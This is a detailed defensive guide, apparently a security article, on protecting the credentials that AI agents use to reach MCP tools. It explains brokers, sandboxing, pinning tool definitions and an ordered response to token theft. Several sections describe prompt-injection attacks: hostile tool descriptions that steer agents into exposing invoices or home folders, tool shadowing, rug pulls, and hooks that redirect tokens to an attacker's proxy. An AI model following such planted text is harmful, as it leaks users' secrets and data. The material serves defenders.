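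Anthropic treated an earlier group of flaws differently. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a malicious repository's configuration could run commands and steal Anthropic API keys when a user cloned and opened the repository. Anthropic's security team worked with Donenfeld and Vanunu on the flaws, two of which have CVE numbers. These attacks didn't require the attacker to already have code running on the user's machine.

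Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all remember a user's approval of a folder in later sessions, even though the folder's contents may change. According to Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each closed a February 2026 report about this without a fix. Antunovic agrees that the tools were working as designed.

A host could defend against the `AGENTS.md` attack by requiring the user's approval before the agent changes its own settings, and by ignoring instruction files in Downloads. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files. But the agent makes the first edit in this attack, and the host controls what the agent may do, even though it can't reliably stop separate malware from editing its configuration.

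### Checklist for a user's machine

These checks should use dummy credentials where possible. A search for a real key should include only its first few characters, because the shell may save the search in its history.

| What to do | How to verify it |
|---|---|
| Keep tokens in the system's credential store | In Codex, set `mcp_oauth_credentials_store` and `cli_auth_credentials_store` to `keyring`, sign in again, and check that `.credentials.json` and `auth.json` are gone from `~/.codex`. For Claude Code on a Mac, check that `~/.claude/.credentials.json` doesn't exist. |
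| Restrict the files that remain | `ls -l` should show `-rw-------`. Under WSL, check the Windows copy too. |
| Remove keys from configuration files | Search the files, then run `git log -p -- .mcp.json` to search old versions. Replace any key that was in a shared repository. |
| Keep keys out of chats and logs | Search `~/.claude/projects`, `~/.codex` and the log folders of other hosts. In Codex, `history.persistence = "none"` turns off saved transcripts. |
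| Protect backups | Find out whether backup and sync tools copy these folders, and whether they encrypt them. |
| Give each local server only its own secret | Add a dummy variable to the shell, then start a test server that lists the names of its variables. The dummy should be missing. |
| Check server addresses | Compare every URL in `~/.claude.json`, `.mcp.json` and `~/.codex/config.toml` with an approved list, and investigate any unexpected `localhost` address. If you suspect tampering, read the files directly, because `claude mcp list` may connect to the servers. |
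| Enforce approved addresses | On a test machine, change one server's address to an unapproved one. The host should refuse to connect. |
| Review hooks and trusted folders | Look for unfamiliar `SessionStart` commands in settings files, and for folders in `~/.claude.json` that you never approved. |
| Start agents only in folders you control | Run `find ~/Downloads -name AGENTS.md -o -name CLAUDE.md`. It should find nothing. |
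| Disconnect unused servers | In Claude Code, run `claude mcp logout <name>` before `claude mcp remove <name>`, because removal alone doesn't revoke the token. Then check the service's list of connected applications. |

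## How to keep one compromised tool from using the others' credentials

If the documents server in the earlier five-tool example is hostile, the attacker already has that server's token, because the client sends it with every request. The attacker also wants access to the user's mail, calendar, customer database and code host.

An attacker who controls one tool can exploit the other tools' credentials in two ways. The attacker can find the secrets in files, memory or the conversation and use them directly, or supply text that leads the agent to use the other tools on the attacker's behalf. Better storage doesn't prevent the second method, because it doesn't require a stolen credential.

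Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a steering attack on a finance team's agent. The agent can use a supplier database, Outlook and an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. An update to the server hides an instruction in its tool description to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the next check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary to the server, which returns a normal-looking answer. The attack may not trigger an alert because the analyst had permission to read the invoices and the team had approved the server. Microsoft presents this as a typical pattern and doesn't name a victim.

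### Isolate each local tool

A local MCP server runs as its own process, but usually under the user's account, so it can read most of the user's files, including other tools' keys. On some systems it can also read the memory or environment variables of the user's other programs.

Running each local server in its own container, or under its own restricted account, closes most of these paths:

- **Files.** Give the server only the folder it needs, read-only if possible. Leave out the home folder and the host's configuration. Also leave out the container system's control socket, because a program that can use it can start a new container with access to the whole machine.
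- **Processes.** Prevent the server from inspecting other programs. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May, recommends AppContainer on Windows, and seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux.
- **Network.** Allow connections only to the service that the tool uses.

A server's own checks on file access can fail, so they don't replace isolation. SlashID's *When the MCP Server Is the Payload* describes two flaws in the Filesystem MCP Server, which was supposed to access only an approved folder. The server checked only whether a path began with the approved folder's path, so approval for `/tmp/allowed_dir` also opened `/tmp/allowed_dir_evil`. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, could also lead the server to any file on the machine. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws. Even before the fix, running the server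 in a container without the files outside the approved folder would have limited the damage.

Network limits also protect legitimate servers from manipulation. In Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, an attacker could supply a web address in place of a cloud resource name. The server then sent a request containing its own identity token to that address (CVE-2026-26118, severity 8.8). InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* uses this case to argue for a list of permitted destinations for each server. The NSA recommends filtering outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods.

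A destination list can't stop a tool from sending data to an attacker who controls the tool's own service, because the tool needs to contact that service to work. The file limits matter more in that case because they leave the tool with less to send.

A remote server can't read the user's disk. It receives only what the client sends, so an attacker who controls the server will usually rely on steering the agent.

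### Keep secrets out of the conversation

The model can copy anything in its context into a tool call. If a user pastes a mail key into the chat, an attacker can write a tool description that lists "the user's mail key" as a parameter, and the model may fill it in. This is another reason to enter keys outside the chat. Tools should also keep tokens out of the results they return.

VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that in most deployments, credentials pass through the agent as it calls tools (*Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*).

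As of revision 2026-07-28, MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls can give the client a handle, a short string that identifies the stored state. The handle is a secret too, though a less obvious one. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that it is part of the conversation, so an attacker who can read or insert text there can obtain or plant one. The server should tie each handle to its user, as described earlier for sessions, so that nobody else can use a copied handle.

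### How a credential broker works

A credential broker holds the secrets and adds them to approved requests, so the agent and its local tools never receive them. Suppose the customer database tool runs in a sandbox and needs to read one record:

1. The owner stores the database token in the broker and lists `crm.example.com` as its only permitted destination.
2. The tool starts with a placeholder where the token would normally be.
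3. The tool sends its request, and the sandbox's network settings route it through the broker:

```
GET /api/customers/48213 HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <placeholder>
```

4. The broker identifies the sandbox and checks the destination against its policy. A stricter policy can also check the method and path, for example by allowing only `GET` requests under `/api/customers/`.
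5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
6. The broker passes the response back to the tool.

If the tool sends the placeholder to `collect.attacker.example` instead, the broker refuses the request or forwards it without the token. The broker has to decrypt an HTTPS request to read and change it, so the sandbox must trust the broker's certificate.

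A remote MCP server still receives its own token, because the broker adds it to the client's request. The broker protects that token from the agent and from other tools, but not from the server's operator.

Two working systems use this design. Docker uses it for sandboxes on a developer's own machine (*Manage credentials*), and Anthropic uses it for Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts (*Authenticate with vaults*).

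| | Docker Sandboxes | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret stays | The system's keychain, or a restricted file on Linux machines without one | Anthropic's vault, which never returns it through the API |
| What the sandbox holds | A marker such as `proxy-managed` | An opaque placeholder |
| Where the secret may go | The domains declared for each service | Listed hosts, or any host that the session's network policy permits |
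| OAuth tokens | The user signs in outside the sandbox, for agents that support it | The vault can refresh MCP access tokens when they expire |

Docker makes a service's secret available to every sandbox unless the user limits it to one with `--sandbox`. Programs in the same sandbox can use the same secrets, so each tool needs its own sandbox to keep it from using another tool's account. Docker's `passthrough: true` option sends the real OAuth token into the sandbox, which defeats much of the purpose of storing credentials outside it.

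Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* tells users to register each key with the domains it may reach. The Anthropic API reference also describes an "unrestricted" setting, which lets the key go to any host the network policy permits. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* found that vault credentials stayed out of the sandbox but that the default network policy allowed full internet access. If a developer combines the unrestricted setting with that default policy, a hostile program could send the key's placeholder to its own server and receive the real key.

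A broker can also expose a secret if it replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request, including the body, as Docker's experimental "custom secrets" do. A hostile tool could save a note containing the placeholder at the permitted service, and the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real secret on the way. The tool could then read the secret back from the note. Where a service supports it, Docker recommends its ordinary method, which writes the secret only into the login header.

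### What a broker can't prevent

A broker stops a tool from copying a secret, but not from misusing it through permitted requests. For example, programs in a Docker sandbox can ask the user's machine to sign with an SSH key but can't read the key. A hostile program could still use those signatures to push code while the sandbox is running.

The NSA describes a similar problem with GitHub's MCP server, which could receive read and write access to all a user's repositories. A compromised tool could read private code and publish it in a public repository. Every request would go to GitHub with a valid credential, so a broker that checks only the destination would approve them all. A token limited to one repository would prevent this, as would a broker policy that checks which repository each request is for.

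The broker still makes recovery easier, because once the owner shuts down the hostile tool, the attacker has no copy of the key to use from another machine.

### How a tool description steers the agent

When a client connects to a server, it requests the server's list of tools with `tools/list`, and the host adds their descriptions to the model's context. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* showed in April 2025 that a hostile description can therefore influence the model before the agent calls any tool. Requiring the user to approve each call to the hostile tool doesn't help, because the agent may never call it.

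In Trail of Bits' example, the tool description includes a claim that the user's operating system needs a prefix on every command. The prefix makes the user's home folder readable and writable by everyone on the machine. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools. Steering other tools can thus let an attacker copy credentials, because the changed permissions expose any tokens stored in the home folder.

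MCP keeps servers apart by giving each its own client, but text from all of them enters the same model context, so the model can carry instructions from one server to another. In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) call one version of this "shadowing", in which the description of tool A changes how the agent uses tool B, for instance by altering an address or adding a parameter. They also describe hostile tools that take over another tool's name or present the original as out of date. Hosts can reduce this confusion by labelling every tool with its server's name.

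*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that the notes on individual parameters, like tool descriptions, can contain arbitrary text that the model reads. A tool's results can too, and even an honest server may return a web page or email that an attacker wrote.

### How often cross-server attacks work

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, ran 847 attack scenarios on agents with MCP tools for files, Git, databases and Slack, plus a purpose-built hostile server. They used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In one experiment they varied the number of connected servers, with one under the attacker's control:

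| | 1 server | 2 servers | 3 servers | 5 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Rate of spread to other servers | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

These figures measure successful manipulation of the agent, not credential theft. They may also be too high for current models, which the experiment didn't include.

The 78.3% figure is often credited to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Dhamsania does this and links to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, which also credits Unit 42 but doesn't name a study. The number and the five-server setup match Maloyan and Namiot's experiment. Their paper cites a Unit 42 article on a different point, which may explain the mistake.

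Maloyan and Namiot also tested rules for passing data between servers:

| Rule | Cross-server attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| An instruction to the model not to pass data without the user's confirmation | 47.2% | Not reported |
| The host asks the user each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| The host blocks all transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Telling the model to be careful helped far less than enforcing a rule outside the model. Blocking all transfers worked best, but the agent then failed about a third of the tasks it could previously complete. The result for asking the user depends on people reading each prompt carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot warn that many would click "Allow" out of habit.

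The paper also proposes a protocol extension, AttestMCP, and reports that it cut cross-server attacks to 8.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because AttestMCP asks the user by default, and asking the user gave 31.7% in the other test. Blocking everything gave exactly 8.7%. If the AttestMCP test used full blocking, users would also face the drop in completed tasks.

### Give each task its own tools

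A hostile tool can steer the agent only toward tools that the agent has. If all five tools share one agent, a hostile documents server can try to use the other four, with six permissions between them. Suppose the user splits them into three agents with separate conversations:

| Task | Tools |
|---|---|
| Writing software | Documents, code host |
| Planning the week | Mail, calendar |
| Answering customers | Customer database |

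The documents server can now reach only the code host. Averaged across the five tools, the number of other tools a hostile one can reach falls from 4 to 0.8.

The split works only if the agents don't share a conversation or memory. Text that one agent passes to another can also contain a hostile instruction. A fixed format reduces this risk because a date or an order number leaves much less room for an instruction than a free-text summary.

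The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that tools for public data are kept separate from tools for health or financial records. An agent that reads web pages then has no access to the customer database. If a task needs both groups, the host can require approval to move data between them.

### Ask before consequential actions

Approval has to come from the host or another component outside the model, because a steered model could skip a step that exists only in its instructions. The approval prompt should show the exact recipient, data and action, because a summary written by the model could leave out the harmful part.

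Deciding which actions need approval is harder. In its internal systems, Microsoft turns on "ask before edits" by default for writing, deleting and changing configuration. This rule would not necessarily have stopped the invoice attack, in which the agent only read records and sent them to an approved checking service. The rule should therefore also cover sending sensitive data to an outside tool. Microsoft's guidance on that attack recommends requiring approval for financial data and external sharing, and using data-loss prevention software to inspect what the agent puts in each tool call.

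Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in the agents they studied. Running code usually required the user's approval, but file operations could run without it, so attacks through files were more likely to succeed.

The host can catch some attacks without asking anyone by checking the parameters of each call. If the bank-details tool accepts only a supplier's name and account number, the host can reject a call with an extra field containing invoices. An attacker could still hide the data in a free-text field, so the owner should also limit each field's length and format.

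Trail of Bits notes that coding tools such as Cursor, Cline and Windsurf let users turn on automatic execution, and that people often use AI for work they don't know well enough to check. So it is better to block routine actions a tool never needs and save approval prompts for actions that are hard to undo.

### Pin tool definitions

A server can be harmless when the user approves it and become malicious later, which researchers call a rug pull. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a hostile server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The agent then exposed messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

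Pinning detects such a change. At approval, the host or gateway puts the tools' names, descriptions and parameter definitions in a standard order and computes a fingerprint:

fingerprint = SHA-256(standardised definitions)

It recalculates the fingerprint whenever the server reconnects or updates its tools. If the fingerprint has changed, it withholds the new definitions from the model until someone has reviewed them. Microsoft compares tool descriptions with the approved version at each connection and blocks calls if the descriptions have changed. According to SlashID, a proposal called ETDI adds signatures and version numbers so that a legitimate update prompts a new approval and an undeclared change fails the check.

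InfoQ suggests approving cosmetic changes automatically, so that reviewers don't start accepting everything. But the invoice attack begins with a change in wording, so a safe version would treat only formatting as cosmetic and send every new sentence in a description to a reviewer.

Pinning has other limits:

- It preserves a description that was hostile from the start, so someone has to read the first version.
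- It doesn't cover a tool's results, which can contain new instructions on every call.
- It doesn't detect a change in a remote server's code if the definitions stay the same. SlashID suggests that a silent change in behaviour fails the check, but a fingerprint of the definitions can't show this.

For the last case, InfoQ recommends monitoring which addresses each server contacts and how much data it moves. It estimates that establishing normal patterns takes two to three weeks of traffic. The operator of a remote server can monitor its outgoing connections, but a customer usually can't.

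### A central gateway or checks in each server?

A company with dozens of MCP servers can't rely on every developer to apply all these measures correctly. An MCP gateway, a proxy between the clients and the servers, applies common rules to their traffic. It can refuse unapproved servers, pin tool definitions, log calls and cut off a compromised server. Kale notes that without sessions, the gateway has to check every request.

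Microsoft recommends that all its internal remote MCP servers sit behind one gateway, with no direct calls to the servers. It says it is still "working toward" complete logging and automatic detection of unknown servers. Microsoft also sells many of the products that its public guidance recommends.

Dhamsania writes that Microsoft and the NSA independently concluded that identity, scope and logging should move into a layer in front of every server. The NSA is more reserved in its guidance, where it supports outgoing proxies and central monitoring but says that MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing" and calls for caution when they handle sensitive data. Much of its advice is about individual tools, such as sandboxing them and checking their parameters.

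The NSA's caution is justified, because a gateway can't do the whole job. InfoQ divides MCP security into four layers (running tools safely, protecting management systems, limiting outgoing connections and detecting changed definitions) and finds that a gateway contributes to only two, and only partly. The checks belong in different places:

| Check | Where to enforce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approved servers, logging and emergency shutdown | Gateway | One change applies to every connection |
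| Pinned definitions | Gateway for remote servers, host for local ones | Messages to a local server normally don't cross the network |
| Token audience and access to individual records | Each server | A request that gets around the gateway should still fail |
| File access and outgoing connections | Operating system and network | A tool can read a file or open a connection without going through the gateway |
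| Approval of consequential actions | Host | The user is present there |

For a single internal tool, checks in the server and host are enough. A gateway is worth adding when a company has more servers than one team can review by hand.

### Does a gateway put every secret in one place?

If the gateway also acts as a credential broker, an intruder who controls it might take the tokens for every user and tool. In a company where 200 employees have five tool credentials each, a compromised broker exposes 1,000 credentials, compared with five for a compromised laptop if there is no broker.

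Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises a given laptop in a year, and q the chance that an attacker compromises the broker. The expected number of copied credentials is:

without a broker: 200 × 5 × p = 1,000p

with a broker: 1,000q

On these assumptions, the broker reduces the expected loss only if it is harder to break into than an average employee's laptop. That should be achievable, because a laptop runs a browser, downloaded packages and an agent that reads untrusted text, while a broker needs to run none of these. A gateway that also runs third-party tools loses this advantage.

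The worst case is still much worse with a broker, but a company can reduce it. It can run separate brokers for separate departments. If four brokers split 1,000 credentials equally, a break-in at one exposes 250. The company can also avoid storing permanent secrets in the broker. Docker can keep a reference to a secret in 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager and fetch the value when a request needs it. It caches the value for 55 minutes by default, but the `--refresh on-demand` setting turns off the cache. An intruder who copies the broker's storage gets only references, though one who controls the running broker can still request the secrets or copy them in transit.

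A gateway doesn't have to hold the tools' long-term secrets. It can check a client's short-lived token and forward the request to the MCP server the token was issued for, while each server keeps its own credentials for outside services. An intruder in the gateway could then copy the tokens that pass through during the break-in, but not the refresh tokens and API keys stored elsewhere.

An attacker who can edit the broker's list of permitted destinations can redirect a token without breaking into its storage. The Claude Code attack described earlier worked similarly, by changing a server's address. A second person should have to approve any change to the list, and neither the agent nor its tools should be able to edit it.

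## What to do when a credential may have been stolen

The owner of a credential rarely has proof of theft at first. More often, the owner sees a warning sign, such as a changed server address or news of a breach at a connected service. Replacing a credential that turns out to be safe causes an interruption, but waiting for proof gives a thief more time. It is a mistake to create the new credential while the attacker can still copy it.

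### The order of response

1. Disconnect the suspect server in every host that uses it, and pause any scheduled jobs that connect to it. This stops clients from sending it more tokens. Save copies of the configuration files and logs before changing anything else, because the next step destroys evidence.

2. Remove malicious packages, hooks and altered addresses. In project files, check the hooks, MCP server entries and environment variables, all of which Donenfeld and Vanunu found attackers could abuse. If unknown code has run on the machine, deleting one hook may not be enough, and reinstalling the system is safer.

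3. Revoke refresh tokens and grants at the authorization server. A grant is the server's record of the user's approval, and the server can keep issuing tokens under it.

4. Rotate client secrets and API keys, which means creating new ones and deleting the old ones. A thief who has the client secret could request another access token between steps 3 and 4, so revoke the application's tokens again once the old secret has stopped working.

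5. Clear stored client registrations. After the Python SDK flaw, for example, The Hacker News reported that registrations saved by older versions stay unattached to any login service even after the upgrade.

6. Sign in again, after comparing the server's address and issuer with a trusted record.

7. Review what the credential was used for. This can take days, so it comes after the steps that cut off access. If the review shows that the thief read other credentials, repeat the procedure for those.

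*Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises organisations to revoke a stolen token immediately and trace the source of the attack later. This is compatible with the order of steps in this section, because revoking a token gives the thief nothing new. A colleague can do step 3 from a clean machine while the cleaning continues. The owner can also delete an API key at once and accept an outage until it is safe to create another. Only the new credentials have to wait until the cleaning is finished. Users should know not to sign in again before then, because their host will probably ask them to as soon as the old token fails.

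The table shows why, using Mitiga's attack, in which a hook changes a server's address to the attacker's proxy every time Claude Code starts:

| Time | The user rotates first | The user cleans first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Revokes the stolen token | Closes Claude Code, then removes the package and hook and corrects the address |
| 10:10 | Signs in again through the proxy, and the attacker copies the new token | Revokes the stolen token |
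| 10:20 | Notices the wrong address and corrects it, but misses the hook | Signs in again at the right address |
| 10:30 | Restarts Claude Code, the hook restores the proxy, and the attacker still has access | Works normally, and the attacker has only a revoked token |

### What revocation does and doesn't end

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a client asks an authorization server to cancel a token. Servers that follow it must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended.

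The difference comes from how services check access tokens. Some services check each token with the authorization server, so a revocation can take effect on the next request. With a self-contained token, such as a signed JWT, the service verifies the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so it can keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires. In Microsoft 365, according to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), administrators can revoke refresh tokens but not access tokens, which last an hour by default.

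| Action | What it normally ends | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the refresh token | The thief's supply of new access tokens | Access tokens the thief already has |
| Revoke only the access token | That token, if the server supports this | The refresh token, which can produce another |
| Replace the client secret | New logins with the old secret | Access tokens already issued |
| Change the user's password | Logins with the old password | Refresh tokens, access tokens and API keys |

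If the owner can revoke only one token, it should be the refresh token, because the server SHOULD then also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. A server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token working.

Changing the password, as many people do first, may not affect the thief at all. IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* allows authorization servers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change but does not require it.

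Replacing a client secret should also disable refresh tokens issued to that client, because a thief can't use them without the secret (Duende Software, 2024). But not every server checks the secret. Miggo describes a flaw in better-auth, a login library whose MCP and OpenID Connect plugins didn't check the client secret when a client presented a refresh token. Anyone with the refresh token and the public client ID could keep getting new tokens until the operator revoked the whole chain of tokens. Version 1.6.11 fixes the flaw, but the possibility of such flaws is a good reason to carry out both step 3 and step 4.

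A success message doesn't prove that access has ended. Under RFC 7009, the server returns status 200 even for an invalid token, so a request with a mistyped token gets the same response as a real revocation. In *Improves conformance to RFC 7009*, Pfeiffer describes a Drupal project whose revocation endpoint reported success for access tokens without revoking them. The owner can make a harmless request with the old token to check that the service refuses it.

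The revocation address needs the same care as the token endpoint, because a client that takes it from false metadata would send a working token to the attacker. Revoking the token on the provider's account page, opened from a saved address, is safer.

### What the thief leaves behind

A thief can use a stolen token to create a new way in that doesn't depend on the token. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a CISA exercise in which the testers used a stolen refresh token to create a new application credential. The defenders focused their response on the user, and the new credential survived. Microsoft reports that a real intruder tried something similar by adding credentials to an application's account, but failed because the account the intruder had taken over lacked the necessary permissions, which is a good argument for narrow scopes.

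The review should therefore list everything created or changed since the earliest possible time of theft:

- API keys, client secrets, SSH keys and certificates
- user accounts, invitations and new administrators
- applications with access to the account
- email forwarding rules and newly registered login devices
- automated jobs and webhooks, which send data to an outside address when something happens

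Neither organisation in the CISA exercise had mature procedures for revoking stolen tokens, according to Wes. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* reports that CISA recommended automating revocation, regularly reviewing applications' permissions and monitoring what their accounts do. The US standards agency NIST has since finalised guidelines on token lifetimes, revocation and logging. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the guidelines mainly concern tokens signed with a private key, so a company that relies on ordinary API keys will need its own procedure for those.

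### A timeline for a stolen client secret

Suppose an automated reporting job sends its client secret to a malicious MCP server at 09:00. The thief uses the secret to get 60-minute access tokens from the real login service, most recently at 09:50. The owner responds at 10:00.

| Response at 10:00 | Old secret stops working | Thief's access tokens stop working |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not until it expires or the owner replaces it | The latest at 10:50, but the thief can get more |
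| Revoke the tokens only; the service checks each token's status | Not until it expires or the owner replaces it | At 10:00, but the thief can get more |
| Replace the secret; tokens are self-contained | 10:00 | 10:50 |
| Replace the secret, but leave the old one valid for a day | 10:00 the next day | As late as 11:00 the next day |
| Replace the secret, then revoke the tokens; the service checks each token's status | 10:00 | 10:00 |
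| The same, but the service remembers each status for five minutes | 10:00 | 10:05 at the latest |
| Replace the secret while the job still connects to the malicious server | 10:00, but the thief receives the new one | No end |

If the old secret stops working at time T and access tokens last for L minutes, the thief's last self-contained token expires no later than T + L. The owner should assume that this token works until 11:00 unless the login service's records show that it was issued earlier. A key that the thief created at 09:10 would still work after every response in the table.

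The service's operator can invalidate self-contained tokens sooner by rejecting any that contain this client ID and were issued before 10:00. Replacing the authorization server's signing key is more drastic because it eventually invalidates every user's tokens. Wes warns that an application may keep accepting the old key from a local cache.

### Signs of a theft

Revision 2026-07-28 requires refresh tokens to be rotated for clients without a secret, so each use of a token replaces it with a new one. This rotation can also reveal a theft if someone tries to reuse a token that has already been replaced.

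Suppose a thief copies refresh token R1, and the client later exchanges R1 for R2. When the thief tries R1, the authorization server detects that it has already been used and revokes R2. If the thief uses R1 first, the client's attempt to use it triggers the same response. The server can't determine which of them is the thief, so both lose access and the user has to sign in again.

Duende Software doesn't consider refresh token rotation a very effective defence. Rotation detects a theft only if the thief and the real client both use the same chain of tokens, so if the user has stopped using the tool, the thief can keep renewing access undetected. Rotation also can't detect the theft of an API key or a machine-to-machine client secret, which involve no refresh token.

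False alarms are common enough to matter. Lucid's *Avoiding false positives in OAuth 2.0 refresh token theft detection* (2023) describes how several open browser tabs can each try to refresh the same expired session, which makes the second attempt look like theft. A network failure can also lose the server's reply, leaving the client with only the old token. Several copies of a coding agent that share one token file could presumably cause the same problem. Some providers allow for this. According to *Failed Token Exchange Occurs When Reusing an Older Refresh Token*, Auth0 accepts the immediately preceding token for a short period but invalidates the whole token family if a client presents an older one. An investigator should check whether the two attempts came from different networks before concluding that the token was stolen.

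Use from an unexpected network or client can be a sign that a token has been stolen. This is easy to monitor for an automated job that always runs from one address, and the service may be able to refuse the job's token from anywhere else. MITRE ATT&CK's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* recommends this kind of restriction where possible. Address checks work less well for people who travel, or for agents that run in a provider's cloud. When Mitiga's researchers had Claude use a token they had captured, Atlassian's audit log recorded an Anthropic IP address, which many companies would expect to see.

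If an attacker changes the server address in the host's configuration, an alert on that change can arrive before the next sign-in, and so before the attacker gets a token. New proxies on the local machine are also worth an alert.

**An unfamiliar authorization server.** The client should log the issuer and the token endpoint's host at every sign-in. In the false-metadata attack, the log would show the genuine issuer beside `login.attacker.example`. The investigator needs a list of the correct issuer and host pairs, because a mismatch alone isn't suspicious: Google's issuer and token endpoint also have different hosts.

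### Logs that identify the tool

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so a thief's request can be identical to the user's. In Mitiga's demonstration, the log recorded a real user, a valid session and a routine search of Jira, Atlassian's project tracker. Mitiga gave the example of a search for tickets that mention credentials, which the user might run many times a week. Only an unusual pattern of activity, such as searches at odd hours or in projects the user never opens, might reveal the thief.

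An MCP server can make the investigation easier by recording the following for each call:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:52:10Z",
  "issuer": "https://login.example.net",
  "subject": "user-1842",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example.org/client.json",
  "audience": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "token_id": "7c1e90b2",
  "scopes": ["documents:read"],
  "source_ip": "203.0.113.40",
  "tool": "read_document",
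  "object": "report-118"
}
```

The subject identifies a user only in combination with the issuer, because two login services can give different people the same ID. In a machine-to-machine login, the subject normally identifies the application instead, so the log should also include the client ID. According to OSV, the official Python SDK records all three values for each session from version 1.27.2 onward, if the server's token check supplies them.

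These values don't show which tool's credential the thief used, because a host with a Client ID Metadata Document has the same client ID at every server, and the same user may have connected all five tools. The token's audience identifies the tool, and the token ID distinguishes the stolen token from those in the user's other sessions. If the token has no ID, the server can log a one-way hash of the token but must never log the token itself.

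A service's log usually records only the API key used for each request. If five tools share a key, nobody can tell from the log which of them leaked it.

When an MCP server calls an outside service, both should keep logs. Each call the service logs should match a tool call or a known background job on the MCP server. A call with no match suggests that someone has copied the server's token and is using it elsewhere.

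### The inventory to prepare beforehand

Companies often leave exposed credentials in place for years. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. As the title suggests, people hesitate to revoke a key when they don't know which programs depend on it.

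An inventory for the earlier five-tool agent might look like this, if the customer database tool runs as an automated job:

| Tool | Credential | Issuer | Scope | Storage place | Revocation page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Access and refresh tokens | `login.example.net` | Read | Laptop keychain | `login.example.net/apps` |
| Mail | Access and refresh tokens | `id.example.com` | Read | Laptop keychain | `id.example.com/connections` |
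| Calendar | Access and refresh tokens | `id.example.com` | Read, write | Laptop keychain | `id.example.com/connections` |
| Customer database | Client secret | `login.crm.example.com` | Read | Secret manager | `login.crm.example.com/clients` |
| Code host | API key | None; the code host creates the key | Read, write, one repository | Secret manager | `code.example.com/settings/keys` |

Mail and calendar share an issuer, so revoking the application's grant there may disconnect both. Each entry should also name the token endpoint, the token's lifetime, the programs that would stop working and someone authorized to revoke the credential. The inventory must not contain the secrets, and the owner should keep a copy off the machines it describes, so malware on them can't change an address or delete the list.

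*Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* (Underhill, 2026) recommends rehearsing the recovery to confirm that it removes every malicious hook. The owner can also use the rehearsal to test the inventory by issuing a test credential for each tool, revoking it using only the page listed in the inventory, and measuring how long the service continues to accept it.
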